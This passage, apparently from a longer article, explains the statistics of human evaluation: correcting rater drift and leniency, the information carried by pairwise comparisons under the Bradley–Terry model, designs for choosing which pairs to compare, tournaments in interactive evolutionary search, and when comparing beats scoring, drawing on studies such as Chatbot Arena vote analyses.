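The same pair's follow-up, *Evaluation of User Fatigue Reduction Through IEC Rating-Scale Mapping* (2005), extended the simulation to seven problems, and corrected scores gave better results on all of them. Wang, Wang and Takagi (2006), in *User Fatigue Reduction by an Absolute Rating Data-trained Predictor in IEC*, also varied the number of repeated items. On the problem they report, the search did better with two to five repeats than with six to ten, probably because repeats leave less room for new candidates. They chose three out of 20, so 15% of the user's judgements still go to items the user has already seen.

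The simulated user rescaled every generation completely, so these simulations show that the correction works on the fault it was designed for. Real people seem to rescale only partly. Wang and Pananjady's workers gave even the first circle in a sequence a higher score if it was large.

The tests with people are less informative. Iwashita, Wang and Takagi (2005) report in *Subjective Evaluation on the Method for Reduction of IEC User's Fatigue* that most users of a computer-graphics lighting system found a good solution faster with the new predictor. In the 2006 study, five women searched 1,486 fashion images for ones that looked "light", "heavy" or "energetic", and six others judged the results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the system with the predictor found more satisfying images, and four of the five searchers said it was more satisfying and less tiring to use. But the other system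 had no predictor, so the test can't separate the benefit of correcting the scores from the benefit of predicting them. The results table is also mislabelled or misread, because by its own definitions the system without the predictor won.

### Lenient, harsh and narrow raters

Raters can differ from one another more than a single rater drifts over time. In 2022, the organisers of WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, asked annotators to score a shared set of about 100 translated segments from 0 to 100. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) found that one English–Japanese annotator never went below 52, while most others gave some scores below 25. Another put all 100 scores between 83 and 87.

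The simplest model of these differences gives each rater an offset and a stretch:

> score = offset + stretch × latent value

Suppose two raters score three items worth 20, 50 and 80. The first rater, with no offset and a stretch of 1, scores them 20, 50 and 80. The second, a lenient rater with an offset of 60 and a stretch of 0.4, scores them 68, 80 and 92. The first rater gives the best item an 80, while the second gives that score to the middle one.

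Standardising removes both differences. For each rater, the analyst subtracts the average of their scores and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. This works perfectly here because both raters scored the same items. When they score different items, standardising also removes real differences in quality. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives an example with four scores per rater:

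| Rater's four scores | Standardised value of a 50 |
|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

The first rater may be harsh or may have received a terrible translation, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Knowles tested how much this matters by deleting the top-ranked translation system from past WMT data and recalculating the rankings. When nearly every rater's batch had included every system, the order of the remaining systems didn't change in any of the 21 rankings. When raters had judged longer documents, and so had seen only some of the systems, the order changed in 17 of 25 rankings. Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places.

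With only a few scores per rater, each rater's average is unreliable. John Langford, who chaired the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, tried adjusting scores for each reviewer and "generally found it significantly harmful" (quoted in Wang and Shah, 2018, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*).

Knowles and Lo recommend calculating each rater's average and spread from a shared calibration set. This is the same idea as repeating items between batches in IEC, and it also requires extra ratings. Those are a small share of the work if each rater goes on to score thousands of items, but a large share if they score only a few hundred. Standardising preserves the shape of a rater's scores, so if someone uses only the two ends of the scale, their scores will still fall into two separate groups. It also doesn't help when raters disagree about which items are better. Among the English–Japanese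 annotators, the median rank correlation between two people's scores was only 0.25, where 1 means the same order.

Another approach is to estimate raters' severity and items' values together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, do this with a Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, for ratings of hateful comments:

> log-odds of choosing level k over level k − 1 = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for level k

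Sachdeva and Boudol placed AI models on a scale built from human ratings and found that more capable models tended to be more severe, meaning slower to call something hateful. The models also used some scales inconsistently. On questions such as whether a comment calls for violence, their thresholds for successive levels were out of order, even though the models agreed closely with one another. High agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that a scale is working.

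### Why comparisons seem to avoid the problem

A rater's offset and stretch don't affect which of two items they prefer. Neither does any other distortion, however irregular, as long as the rater gives better items higher scores. Many researchers have concluded that only the order of a rater's scores is worth keeping. Wang and Shah quote one group's argument that viewers "often use completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences".

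Comparing items side by side also avoids drift over time, since the person applies one standard to both. Ordering items by their old scores is less reliable, since some workers misordered circles they remembered correctly. But comparison results depend on the opponents. A translation system that often faces weak opponents will win more often, so a plain count of wins overstates its quality. The Bradley–Terry model can adjust for this by estimating the opponents' quality too.

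### How miscalibrated scores can still beat rankings

Wang and Shah argue that scores contain useful information beyond their order. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer scores both items, so any method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right 50% of the time. The reviewers' scales can be distorted in any way, as long as each reviewer would give the better item a higher score.

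Suppose the harsh reviewer would give the better item 3 and the worse one 1, while the lenient reviewer would give them 9 and 8. There are two possible assignments:

| Who scores the better item | Better item's score | Worse item's score | Gap | Higher score is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 9 | 1 | 8 | the better item |
| Harsh reviewer | 3 | 8 | 5 | the worse item |

Always choosing the item with the higher score is right in one case and wrong in the other, so it does no better than guessing. But the gap between the scores is smaller in the wrong case, as it is for any two reviewers whose scales produce one case of each kind. The gap in the right case minus the gap in the wrong case is (9 − 1) − (8 − 3), which equals (9 − 8) + (3 − 1). Each bracket in the second expression is how much higher one reviewer scores the better item than the worse one, so both are positive.

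A large gap therefore deserves more trust than a small one, but nobody knows what counts as large for these two reviewers. Wang and Shah's solution is to choose the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap:

> probability of choosing the higher-scored item = ½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

This gives 94.4% for a gap of 8 and 91.7% for a gap of 5. The method is right 94.4% of the time under the first assignment and 8.3% under the second, for an average of 51.4%.

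The rule is equivalent to choosing a secret threshold at random, then picking the item with the higher score if the gap exceeds the threshold and tossing a coin otherwise. If the threshold is below both gaps or above both, the rule is right half the time. If it falls between them, the rule follows the correct gap and tosses a coin on the misleading one, so it is right 75% of the time. A random threshold always has some chance of falling between the gaps, which raises the rule's overall accuracy above 50%. Wang and Shah prove that every rule without randomness does no better than 50% for some pair of reviewers.

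With 1,001 such pairs of reviewers, a majority vote over their separate decisions would turn an edge of 1.4 percentage points into an accuracy of about 81%. Wang and Shah also extend the method to longer lists in which each reviewer scores two items. The extended method keeps every order the reviewers gave and uses the scores only to help rank neighbouring items that those orders leave undecided. If every true ranking is equally likely, this recovers the exact ranking more often than any method that uses the orders alone. Scores can do better than orders because they contain the reviewer's ranking and some information about the size of the gaps.

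The randomised method that provides this guarantee makes more errors than always choosing the higher score when reviewers are well calibrated. In one simulation with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, it was wrong about 38% of the time, while choosing the higher score made no errors. Wang and Shah limit their claim to careful work such as peer review. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and ranking is often easier and faster.

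## What a single pairwise choice reveals

A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a system has to count how often A wins to estimate how much better A is than B. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the difference in latent value under the Bradley–Terry model is estimated as the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. The precision of that estimate depends on the size of the difference.

Call the difference d and the chance that A wins p. A comparison reveals a lot about d if p changes quickly as d changes, and little if the outcome is mostly luck. On the Bradley–Terry curve, the rate of change is p(1 − p). The variance of the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is also p(1 − p). Fisher information, the standard measure of what one observation reveals, is the square of the rate of change divided by the variance:

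> information in one comparison = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

Information adds up over independent comparisons, so after n of them the estimated difference has this standard error:

> standard error = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

| Difference | Chance that the better item wins | Information in one comparison | Standard error after 100 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
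|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.23 | 3,760 |

Lopsided pairs give poor estimates because the estimate depends on a few upsets. If A has won 50 of 100 comparisons, changing one loss to a win raises the estimated difference from 0 to 0.04. If A has won 95, the same change raises it from 2.94 to 3.18, so a careless click shifts the estimate about six times as far. At a true difference of 5, there is a 51% chance that A wins all 100 comparisons, which makes the best-fitting difference infinite.

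Yes/no questions also work best for items close to the cut-off, and in a comparison the opponent is the cut-off.

### Close pairs are informative but hard to judge

The most informative pairs are also the hardest for people to judge. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

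Close pairs were still the better use of time in that experiment. Across all participants, the fitted curve gives the better bar about a 97% chance of being chosen at the largest difference, so each choice there gives about an eighth as much information as a choice between equal bars. Choices between equal bars took longer but still gave about five times as much information per second. But a second spent on two near-identical options may be more tiring than a second spent on an easy choice, and judging two paragraphs is a different task from judging two bars.

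"Information" here means information about the size of the difference. If a system only needs to know which item is better, close pairs require many comparisons. At a difference of 3, a single comparison gives the right order 95% of the time. At a difference of 0.2, a majority vote needs about 270 comparisons to be that reliable, and the answer matters little because the two items are almost equally good.

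*Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends training reward models on pairs whose outcome is uncertain and which together cover a wide range of differences between answers. Algorithms that pick the next question often build on this idea.

### Which pairs to compare

A system can estimate how two items compare even if no one has compared them directly. If people have compared A with B and B with C, the system can add the two differences to estimate how A compares with C, although the errors add up too. Statisticians represent this as a comparison graph, with a dot for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. If the graph has two separate pieces, the system can't estimate how items in one piece compare with those in the other, however many comparisons people make within each piece.

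A single link between the pieces makes the estimate possible but imprecise. Suppose a team has ten items of similar worth and a budget of 315 comparisons. It can spread them evenly over all 45 pairs, or it can form two clusters of five, compare every pair within each cluster, and join the clusters through one linking pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard errors are:

| Design | Comparisons of each pair | Error for two items in the same cluster | Error for two unlinked items in different clusters |
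|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs | 7 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Two clusters, one link (21 pairs) | 15 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The two designs are about equally precise within a cluster, but between clusters the error is double that of the even design, because only the 15 comparisons on the link show how the clusters compare. Matching the even design's precision would take about four times as many comparisons with ten items, and 27 times as many with 100. If the link's two items differ by 3, there is also a 48% chance that one of them wins all 15 comparisons, which makes the estimated gap between the clusters infinite.

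*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves general results of this kind for the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. With the best sets of pairs, the worst-case total squared error grows with the square of the number of items, so doubling the items quadruples the error. If the items form two clusters joined by a single compared pair, or a chain in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, the error grows at least as fast as the cube of that number.

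A good design can leave out most pairs. An expander graph gives each item only a few opponents but leaves no group of items poorly connected to the rest. With 100 items and four opponents each, it uses 200 pairs instead of 4,950, and the error grows at the same rate as with all pairs. Comparing every item with one common reference also achieves this rate, but the reference has to be well chosen. If the reference beats every other item by 3, each comparison carries less than a fifth of the maximum information.

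Shah and colleagues tested five comparison graphs with online workers, who compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between American cities. They recruited 140 workers for each task and assigned them to the graphs at random. Comparing all pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain gave the largest, broadly as the theory predicts. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) extends the theory to irregular sets of pairs, where the largest error on any item depends roughly on how efficiently information spreads through the graph.

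Chatbot training data can break this rule in an extreme way. The contractors who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons alone never connect an answer about cooking to an answer about tax. The reward model links them through the assumption that whatever makes an answer good on one prompt also makes answers good on others.

### Knockout tournaments

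Comparing all pairs of 16 candidates takes 120 choices, far too many for one generation of a breeding search. A knockout tournament needs only 15, because each choice eliminates one candidate until one is left.

If the user is perfectly consistent, the best candidate always wins, but the rest of the order is less reliable. The second-best candidate reaches the final only if the draw puts it in the other half, which happens 53% of the time. In one draw out of 15, it meets the best candidate in the first round and is eliminated in the same round as the worst. Noise in the user's choices makes the winner unreliable too. If the best candidate leads each of the others by 1 in Bradley–Terry units, it has a 29% chance of winning all four of its matches. With a lead of 3, the chance is 82%.

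*A Study on Application of Fitness Inference Method to PC-IGA* (Watanabe, Yoshikawa and Furuhashi, 2007) describes a method that breeds new candidates during the tournament. The winners of two matches become parents, and their offspring replace the two losers. Nine people with normal hearing used this method to adjust a hearing aid for sounds degraded to imitate hearing loss. They also used a conventional system, in which they rated 20 sounds on five levels and then reviewed the sorted list to correct their ratings.

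All nine participants found each generation easier with the tournament, and eight found the whole session easier. The ninth had found a satisfactory setting in the first generation of the conventional system. The tournament may have been easier partly because it required fewer judgements, since people using the conventional system had to go through 20 sounds twice. Participants complained that similar sounds were hard to compare, that matches between two clearly bad sounds seemed pointless, and that it felt unfair when a bad sound advanced because it had met a worse one.

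Users also have to judge the same candidate up to four times in a tournament of 16. Takenouchi, Tokumaru and Muranaka (2010), in *Interactive Genetic Algorithm with Tournament Evaluation Applying Win-loss Result Presumption*, suspect that this repetition lowers motivation.

Başkent, Eiler and Edwards (2007), in *Using Genetic Algorithms with Subjective Input from Human Subjects*, took the opposite approach and had listeners compare every pair. They limited the population to six candidates, or 15 pairs per generation. Nine people with normal hearing listened to distorted speech and chose the clearer sentence in each pair, while a genetic algorithm searched 4,845 possible settings. The researchers knew which setting distorted speech least, so they could check the results by testing how many words people understood.

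The search took about eight generations and 25 minutes on average. Listeners understood about 3 percentage points fewer words with the settings it found than with the best setting, but with only nine listeners this difference was not statistically significant. A few runs ended with clearly worse settings. Başkent and colleagues think the search worked despite inconsistent answers because it compared every pair afresh in each generation. They warn that with fewer comparisons, a mistake could carry over into later generations. They also think the method is poorly suited to subtle adjustments, where listeners can barely hear a difference.

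### Each newcomer against its parent

A tournament produces a partial ranking because a genetic algorithm needs one to choose parents. Differential evolution is a search method that doesn't need a ranking at all. It creates a variation on each candidate by taking some other candidate as a base and adding a fraction F of the difference between two more:

> mutant = base + F × (one candidate − another candidate)

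The program then mixes the mutant's settings with those of the existing candidate, its parent, to make a newcomer. The newcomer replaces the parent if it is better. A user can decide this with one comparison, so 16 candidates need 16 comparisons per generation, and a wrong choice affects only one place in the population. However, the program discards a newcomer that narrowly loses to an excellent parent, even if the newcomer is better than every other candidate.

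Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparison-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, noticed that earlier interactive versions of differential evolution had lost this advantage by asking users to pick the better candidates from a screen of eight. In simulations, they compared their own version with a genetic algorithm that used ratings and with two kinds of knockout tournament, one of which also recorded how much better each winner was. The simulated user's preferences followed a function with four overlapping peaks in 3, 5, 7 or 10 dimensions, and the user judged quality on only five levels. Each method used 16 candidates and ran 100 times for 100 generations.

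Differential evolution ended up ahead, but its lead became significant only after about 10 generations on the three-dimensional task and 40 on the harder ones. Forty generations would take 640 comparisons. Takagi and Pallez estimate that people manage 10 to 20 generations, or 30 at most, so on the harder tasks they would stop before the lead became significant.

The simulation also gave the method some advantage by using a variant that takes the best candidate in the population as its base, even though comparisons between newcomers and parents don't identify that candidate. But the five-level judgements may have hurt the method's performance, since people can often see differences between neighbouring items that they would rate the same.

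Takagi and Pallez called the advantage of comparing two candidates over comparing all of them "obvious", but they didn't measure fatigue. They concluded that differential evolution would be the better choice even if it only matched the genetic algorithm's speed. The advantage is plausible for sounds and films, which people can't take in side by side. It is less certain for pictures, because people can see a whole screen of them at a glance and pick a favourite with one click.

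Later tests with people have been encouraging but weak. In *User's favorite scent design using paired comparison-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2010), over ten generations of the search, participants smelled two scents at a time and chose the one they preferred. When they later rated scents from different stages, those from later stages tended to get higher ratings.

Ravizza, Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Method for Target Curve Selection*, used the method to tune headphones. Twenty-four students compared sound profiles that varied in ten frequency bands. Each student made about 40 comparisons, over eight generations of five candidates. Sessions averaged about 31 minutes, including a final round of ratings. By the end, the variation among a listener's five candidates had fallen by more than 40%.

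Ravizza and colleagues take this convergence as a sign that listeners chose consistently, because they expect inconsistent answers to produce none. But a population of five converges towards a single candidate even when the answers are random, because descendants of a few candidates gradually crowd out the rest. A rough calculation with their settings gives a fall of around a third for listeners who choose at random.

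A follow-up test is better evidence. Twenty-two people rated the best evolved profile 3.74 out of 5 on average and the starting profile 3.51, a small but statistically significant gain. The starting profile perhaps left little room for improvement, because it came from the middle of a range that listeners had liked in an earlier study. Neither this experiment nor the scent study compared the method with a search based on ratings, so neither can show whether comparisons save effort.

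Asking people to choose among three candidates instead of two may help. In *Local Fitness Landscape from Paired Comparison-Based Memetic Search in Interactive Differential Evolution*, Pei and Takagi report significantly better performance with three-way comparisons. Shah and colleagues' theory suggests that such gains are limited, because picking the best of a small, fixed number of items changes the error by a constant factor but not the rate at which it grows with the total number of items.

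### What a choice leaves out

A single choice shows which item the person preferred but almost nothing about how strongly. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing calculates that a choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the difference, including its direction, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still very little but far more than the choice did.

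Repeated choices reveal how strong a preference is only because people are inconsistent. A perfectly consistent reader would choose A over B every time, whether A was slightly better or vastly better. When judgments are noisy, a narrow preference sometimes flips but a strong one rarely does, so the proportion of wins reflects the size of the gap. Noise similarly helps recover detail lost when people round their ratings. People can also report the strength of a preference directly in a graded comparison.

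A plain comparison also can't show that both items are bad. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, avoids this with four buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed in that time.

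About 17% of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models the share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so the increase doesn't seem to come only from new, harsher voters. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as better models became available.

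Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This is good evidence that comparisons are not prone to scale drift outside the laboratory. It also means that the change would not have appeared at all in data from a site with only two buttons.

A draw can be weak evidence that two language models are close in strength, although many rankings treat it that way, as chess ratings do. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that draws made up 30–40% of the votes in three sets of Chatbot Arena data, but that models with similar ratings were hardly more likely to draw than models far apart. Draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones.

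Tang and colleagues also ran four rating systems with and without draws. Leaving draws out improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by a relative 0.5–3% on average. A draw may still mean that the two answers were equally good, but it is little evidence of how the models compare, because a strong model and a weak one will both name the capital of France correctly.

### An even split can hide a large difference

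If people split almost evenly between two answers to a medical question, the answers may be about equally good, or one may contain a dangerous dosing error that few readers notice in the fluent text. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in latent value.

Xing separates them by adding two terms to the model:

> log-odds of choosing A = bias + attention × (a − b)

Attention is the share of the true gap between two answers that affects the person's choice. Bias covers habits such as favouring the longer answer. With no bias and an attention of 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If the dosage error creates a true gap of 3 but attention is 0.1, people choose the safe answer 57% of the time, as they would with full attention and a gap of 0.3.

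Low attention also reduces the information in each choice:

> information in one comparison = attention² × p(1 − p)

In the dosage example this comes to 0.0024, about a hundredth of the maximum, even though the vote is nearly even. Measuring the gap to within 0.47 would take about 1,850 comparisons, compared with 100 at full attention. The larger figure assumes that attention is already known to be 0.1. If it isn't known, no number of comparisons is enough, because the choices reveal only attention multiplied by the gap. So near-even pairs are the most informative only if people can see how the two items differ.

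Sensitivity also varies a lot between people. In the experiment with tilted bars, the most sensitive participant responded to a given difference six times as strongly as the least sensitive one. For close pairs, that makes each of the most sensitive participant's choices about 36 times as informative. Eyesight, effort and attention could account for some of this variation.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three items whose latent values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose that C's faults are obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the results might be:

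| Pair | True difference | Attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.2 | A wins 55–45 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.1 | A wins 55–45 |
| B against C | 1 | 1.0 | B wins 73–27 |

The better item wins every pairing, but B has 118 wins in total and A has only 110. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by total wins, so it puts B first. More votes in the same proportions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

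### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

No single set of latent values fits the results in that example. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds must add up along a chain. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 77% of the time, not 55%. Statisticians call the part of the data that doesn't add up the cyclic component. In extreme cases, it produces fully circular preferences.

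Xing looked for such a component in a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce some cyclic variation, so he simulated voters who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The cyclic component averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them.

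Inattention is only one possible explanation. Pooling the votes of people with different tastes can also produce cycles, even if each person is consistent. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Chatbot Arena votes also mix many kinds of question, and one model may be better at code and another at poetry. Xing found the largest excess on coding questions, where faults are often hard to spot, but with so few votes per subject this result could easily be chance.

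The result also depends on how ties are counted. Counting each tie as half a win for both models left the evidence for cycles just short of the usual threshold for significance. The misfit is also small, at about 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for chance. A single latent value seems to be a good approximation for ranking whole models by their average performance. These averages are much less informative about individual answers, where a hidden error can matter most.

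## When comparing beats scoring

Scoring seems to give the most information if we simply count bits. Suppose a user sees 16 candidates and can click one favourite, make the 15 pairwise choices in a knockout tournament, or rate every candidate on five levels.

| Format | Responses | Most information in total | Most information per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on one favourite | 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
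| Knockout tournament | 15 | 15 bits | 1 bit |
| Five-level ratings | 16 | 37 bits | 2.3 bits |

The ratings can provide more than twice as much information as the tournament for one extra response. Comparing all 120 pairs adds less information than the number of answers suggests, because many of a consistent user's answers follow from earlier ones. The full order of 16 candidates contains only 44 bits.

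But these are only upper limits. If scoring is much noisier than comparing, ratings can still tell the system less.

### Seven tasks in two formats

Shah and colleagues tested this in 2014 with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly gave each worker either a scoring version or a comparing version. In one task, workers with the scoring version estimated the age of the person in each photograph, while workers with the comparing version said which of two people looked older.

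To measure both formats the same way, the team turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items scored higher. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those two tasks the "error" is how often workers disagreed.

The team published different figures for the same seven tasks a year later, in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

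| Task | Comparing, 2014 | Scoring, 2014 | Comparing, revised | Scoring, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
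| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

In the 2014 figures, comparing beats scoring on every task, most strikingly on city distances. In the revised figures, which Shah and colleagues kept in the 2016 journal version, the city-distance gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to 3, and scoring beats comparing on taglines. Only the gaps for circles and piano notes look too large to be chance. Most of the other tasks had a few hundred answers per format, too few to establish a difference of 2 to 4 points.

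Comparing also looked much faster. Workers took 31 seconds to compare the photographs and 70 seconds to score them. But those are times for the whole task, and the two groups didn't give the same number of answers. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, list the items and responses for six of the tasks. Their counts imply that each worker in the comparing group made half as many judgements as there were items, so ten photographs meant ten scores or five comparisons. Dividing the revised times by these numbers gives a different picture:

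| Task | Items | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages in photographs | 10 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Relevance of search results | 20 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 8 | 79 | 66 |
| Quality of taglines | 10 | 50 | 34 |

A comparison took about as long as a score, except for taglines, where it took nearly 50% longer. Workers still got through items faster when comparing, since each comparison covers two. Comparing therefore saves time if people only need to look at every item once, but not if a system needs a certain number of judgements.

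### Why scores don't already contain the comparisons

There is a mathematical argument that comparisons can never be better than scores. Anyone with scores can turn them into comparisons by checking which is higher. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing data can't add information about whatever produced it. So the scores must contain at least as much information as the comparisons.

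The theorem holds only for comparisons calculated from the scores. When a person looks at two circles and picks the larger one, the choice is a new measurement with its own noise, because the person doesn't first estimate each area as a percentage of its box and then subtract. Workers' direct comparisons of circles were wrong 6% of the time, while the comparisons the team derived from their scores were wrong 17% of the time. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a direct choice gives about 0.67 bits of information about which circle is larger, and a derived one about 0.34.

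Rastogi and colleagues tested whether direct and derived comparisons follow the same pattern of answers. Across the six tasks together, they found a clear difference (p = 0.003; chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand), but only the photograph task showed a significant difference on its own. This supports the view that people compare by a different process than they score, at least for some tasks. The test doesn't measure which set of answers is more accurate, so the evidence that direct comparisons are less noisy comes from the error rates.

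### The break-even point

To beat ratings, comparisons must be less noisy, and how much less is easiest to derive for items of almost equal worth. Suppose a team has d items and n judgements to spread evenly. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in one rating and, as before, let s be the standard deviation of the noise on the difference in one comparison.

With ratings, each item gets n/d of them, so its average has a variance of σ²d/n. The estimated difference between two items combines two such averages:

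> variance when scoring = 2σ² × d / n

A comparison gives only a yes/no answer about a difference. As with yes/no ratings, it takes at least π/2 such answers to match one direct measurement with the same noise, so each comparison is at best as informative as a direct measurement with a variance of (π/2)s².

Each pair gets 2n / (d(d − 1)) comparisons. The team can estimate the difference between A and B from their own comparisons and also indirectly, through each of the other items. An indirect route adds two errors, so it is worth half as much as the direct one. There are d − 2 indirect routes, and together with the direct one they are worth d/2 direct routes. This gives:

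> variance when comparing = (π/2) × s² × (d − 1) / n

Comparing is therefore more precise, for the same number of judgements, when

> s² / σ² < (4/π) × d / (d − 1)

| Number of items | Comparing wins if its noise variance is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.55 times that of a rating |
| 3 | 1.91 times |
| 5 | 1.59 times |
| 10 | 1.41 times |
| 100 | 1.29 times |
| Very many | 1.27 times |

A natural benchmark is a person who compares two items by forming a separate impression of each, as a rater would, and picking the higher one. The two errors add, so s² is twice σ². At that ratio, comparing beats rating with two items but loses with three or more unless it has some other advantage. With very many items, it takes 57% more judgements to reach the same precision.

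Comparing can beat scoring for several reasons. Seeing two items side by side may make the difference between them easier to judge. Comparing also avoids rounding. On a hundred-point scale with evaluator noise of 10, cutting the scale to three levels nearly doubles the variance of a rating, which is enough to make comparing the better choice even if the evaluator simply subtracts one impression from the other. Cutting it to five levels is not enough. Finally, comparing avoids differences between lenient and harsh raters. If different people rate different items, and their offsets vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance of a rating doubles, which again makes comparing the better choice.

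Items that differ a lot have the opposite effect, because lopsided comparisons are less informative. With two items, the threshold falls from 2.55 to 1.75 when the better one wins 84% of the time, and to 0.52 when it wins 98%. This matters less to a system that only needs the order of the items.

The error rates from the crowdsourced tasks give a rough idea of where real tasks fall. In the Thurstone model, an error rate of 20% on piano notes means that a typical difference between two notes is 0.84 times s. An error rate of 29% for derived comparisons means that the same difference is 0.55 times √2 × σ, the noise in the gap between two scores. So s² is about 0.9 times σ², which is below the threshold of 1.41 for ten items, and it stays below after adjusting for the notes not being closely matched. For city distances, the revised error rates make s² about 1.6 times σ², above the threshold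 of 1.36 for 16 items. The 2014 figures would have given 0.02, so the result depends heavily on one revised number. The calculation also treats all pairs in a task as equally hard, so it can't settle a close case.

It also shows that fewer errors are not enough. In the 2016 version, Shah and colleagues conclude from their table that s is generally less than √2 × σ, which puts the ratio of variances below 2. With many items, comparing beats scoring only if that ratio is below about 1.27.

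### Counting items read

The calculation so far treats a comparison and a rating as equally costly, which fits most of the times above. It doesn't fit long texts, where people spend most of their time reading. Comparing two essays means reading two essays, so a budget that pays for n ratings pays for only n/2 comparisons. That cuts every threshold in half:

> s² / σ² < (2/π) × d / (d − 1)

With many items, comparing beats scoring only if the noise variance of a comparison is below 0.64 times that of a rating. With two items, the threshold is 1.27 times, so even then a person who compares by subtracting one impression from another would do better to score the items.

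Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Separation*, found a similar penalty in a different problem. Checking whether a classifier makes errors at the same rate for different groups normally requires a correct label for every test case. They showed that comparisons between cases can replace the labels, but the check then needs twice as many pairs as labelled cases. Each pair contains two cases, so people have to look at four times as many cases. Xi and colleagues consider this worthwhile because comparing is easier than labelling, an assumption they take from earlier psychology research and did not test.

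A team can reduce the reading by reusing items. Someone who compares essay A with B, C and D in a row reads four essays instead of six, but has to remember A.

### What the minimax theorem settles

Shah and colleagues also approached the question with a general theorem. They asked how large the error is for the best possible method of estimation when the true values are as unfavourable as they can be, which statisticians call the minimax error. For scoring, the average squared error per item is exactly

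> σ² × d / n

For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, they prove that it lies between two limits:

> 0.0008κ × s² × d / n  and  (5/κ²) × s² × d / n

Here κ depends on how far apart the items can be relative to the noise. If no item lies more than B from the average, κ is Φ(2B/s) × (1 − Φ(2B/s)). It is close to 1/4 when the items are closely matched and shrinks towards zero as they spread out.

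The errors from comparing and scoring both grow in proportion to the number of items and shrink in proportion to the number of judgements, so neither format gains a steady advantage as a project grows. If comparing is much better in a study with 20 items and 1,000 judgements, it should also be better with 200 items and 50,000 judgements. The choice depends on the noise in each format and on how widely the items are spread.

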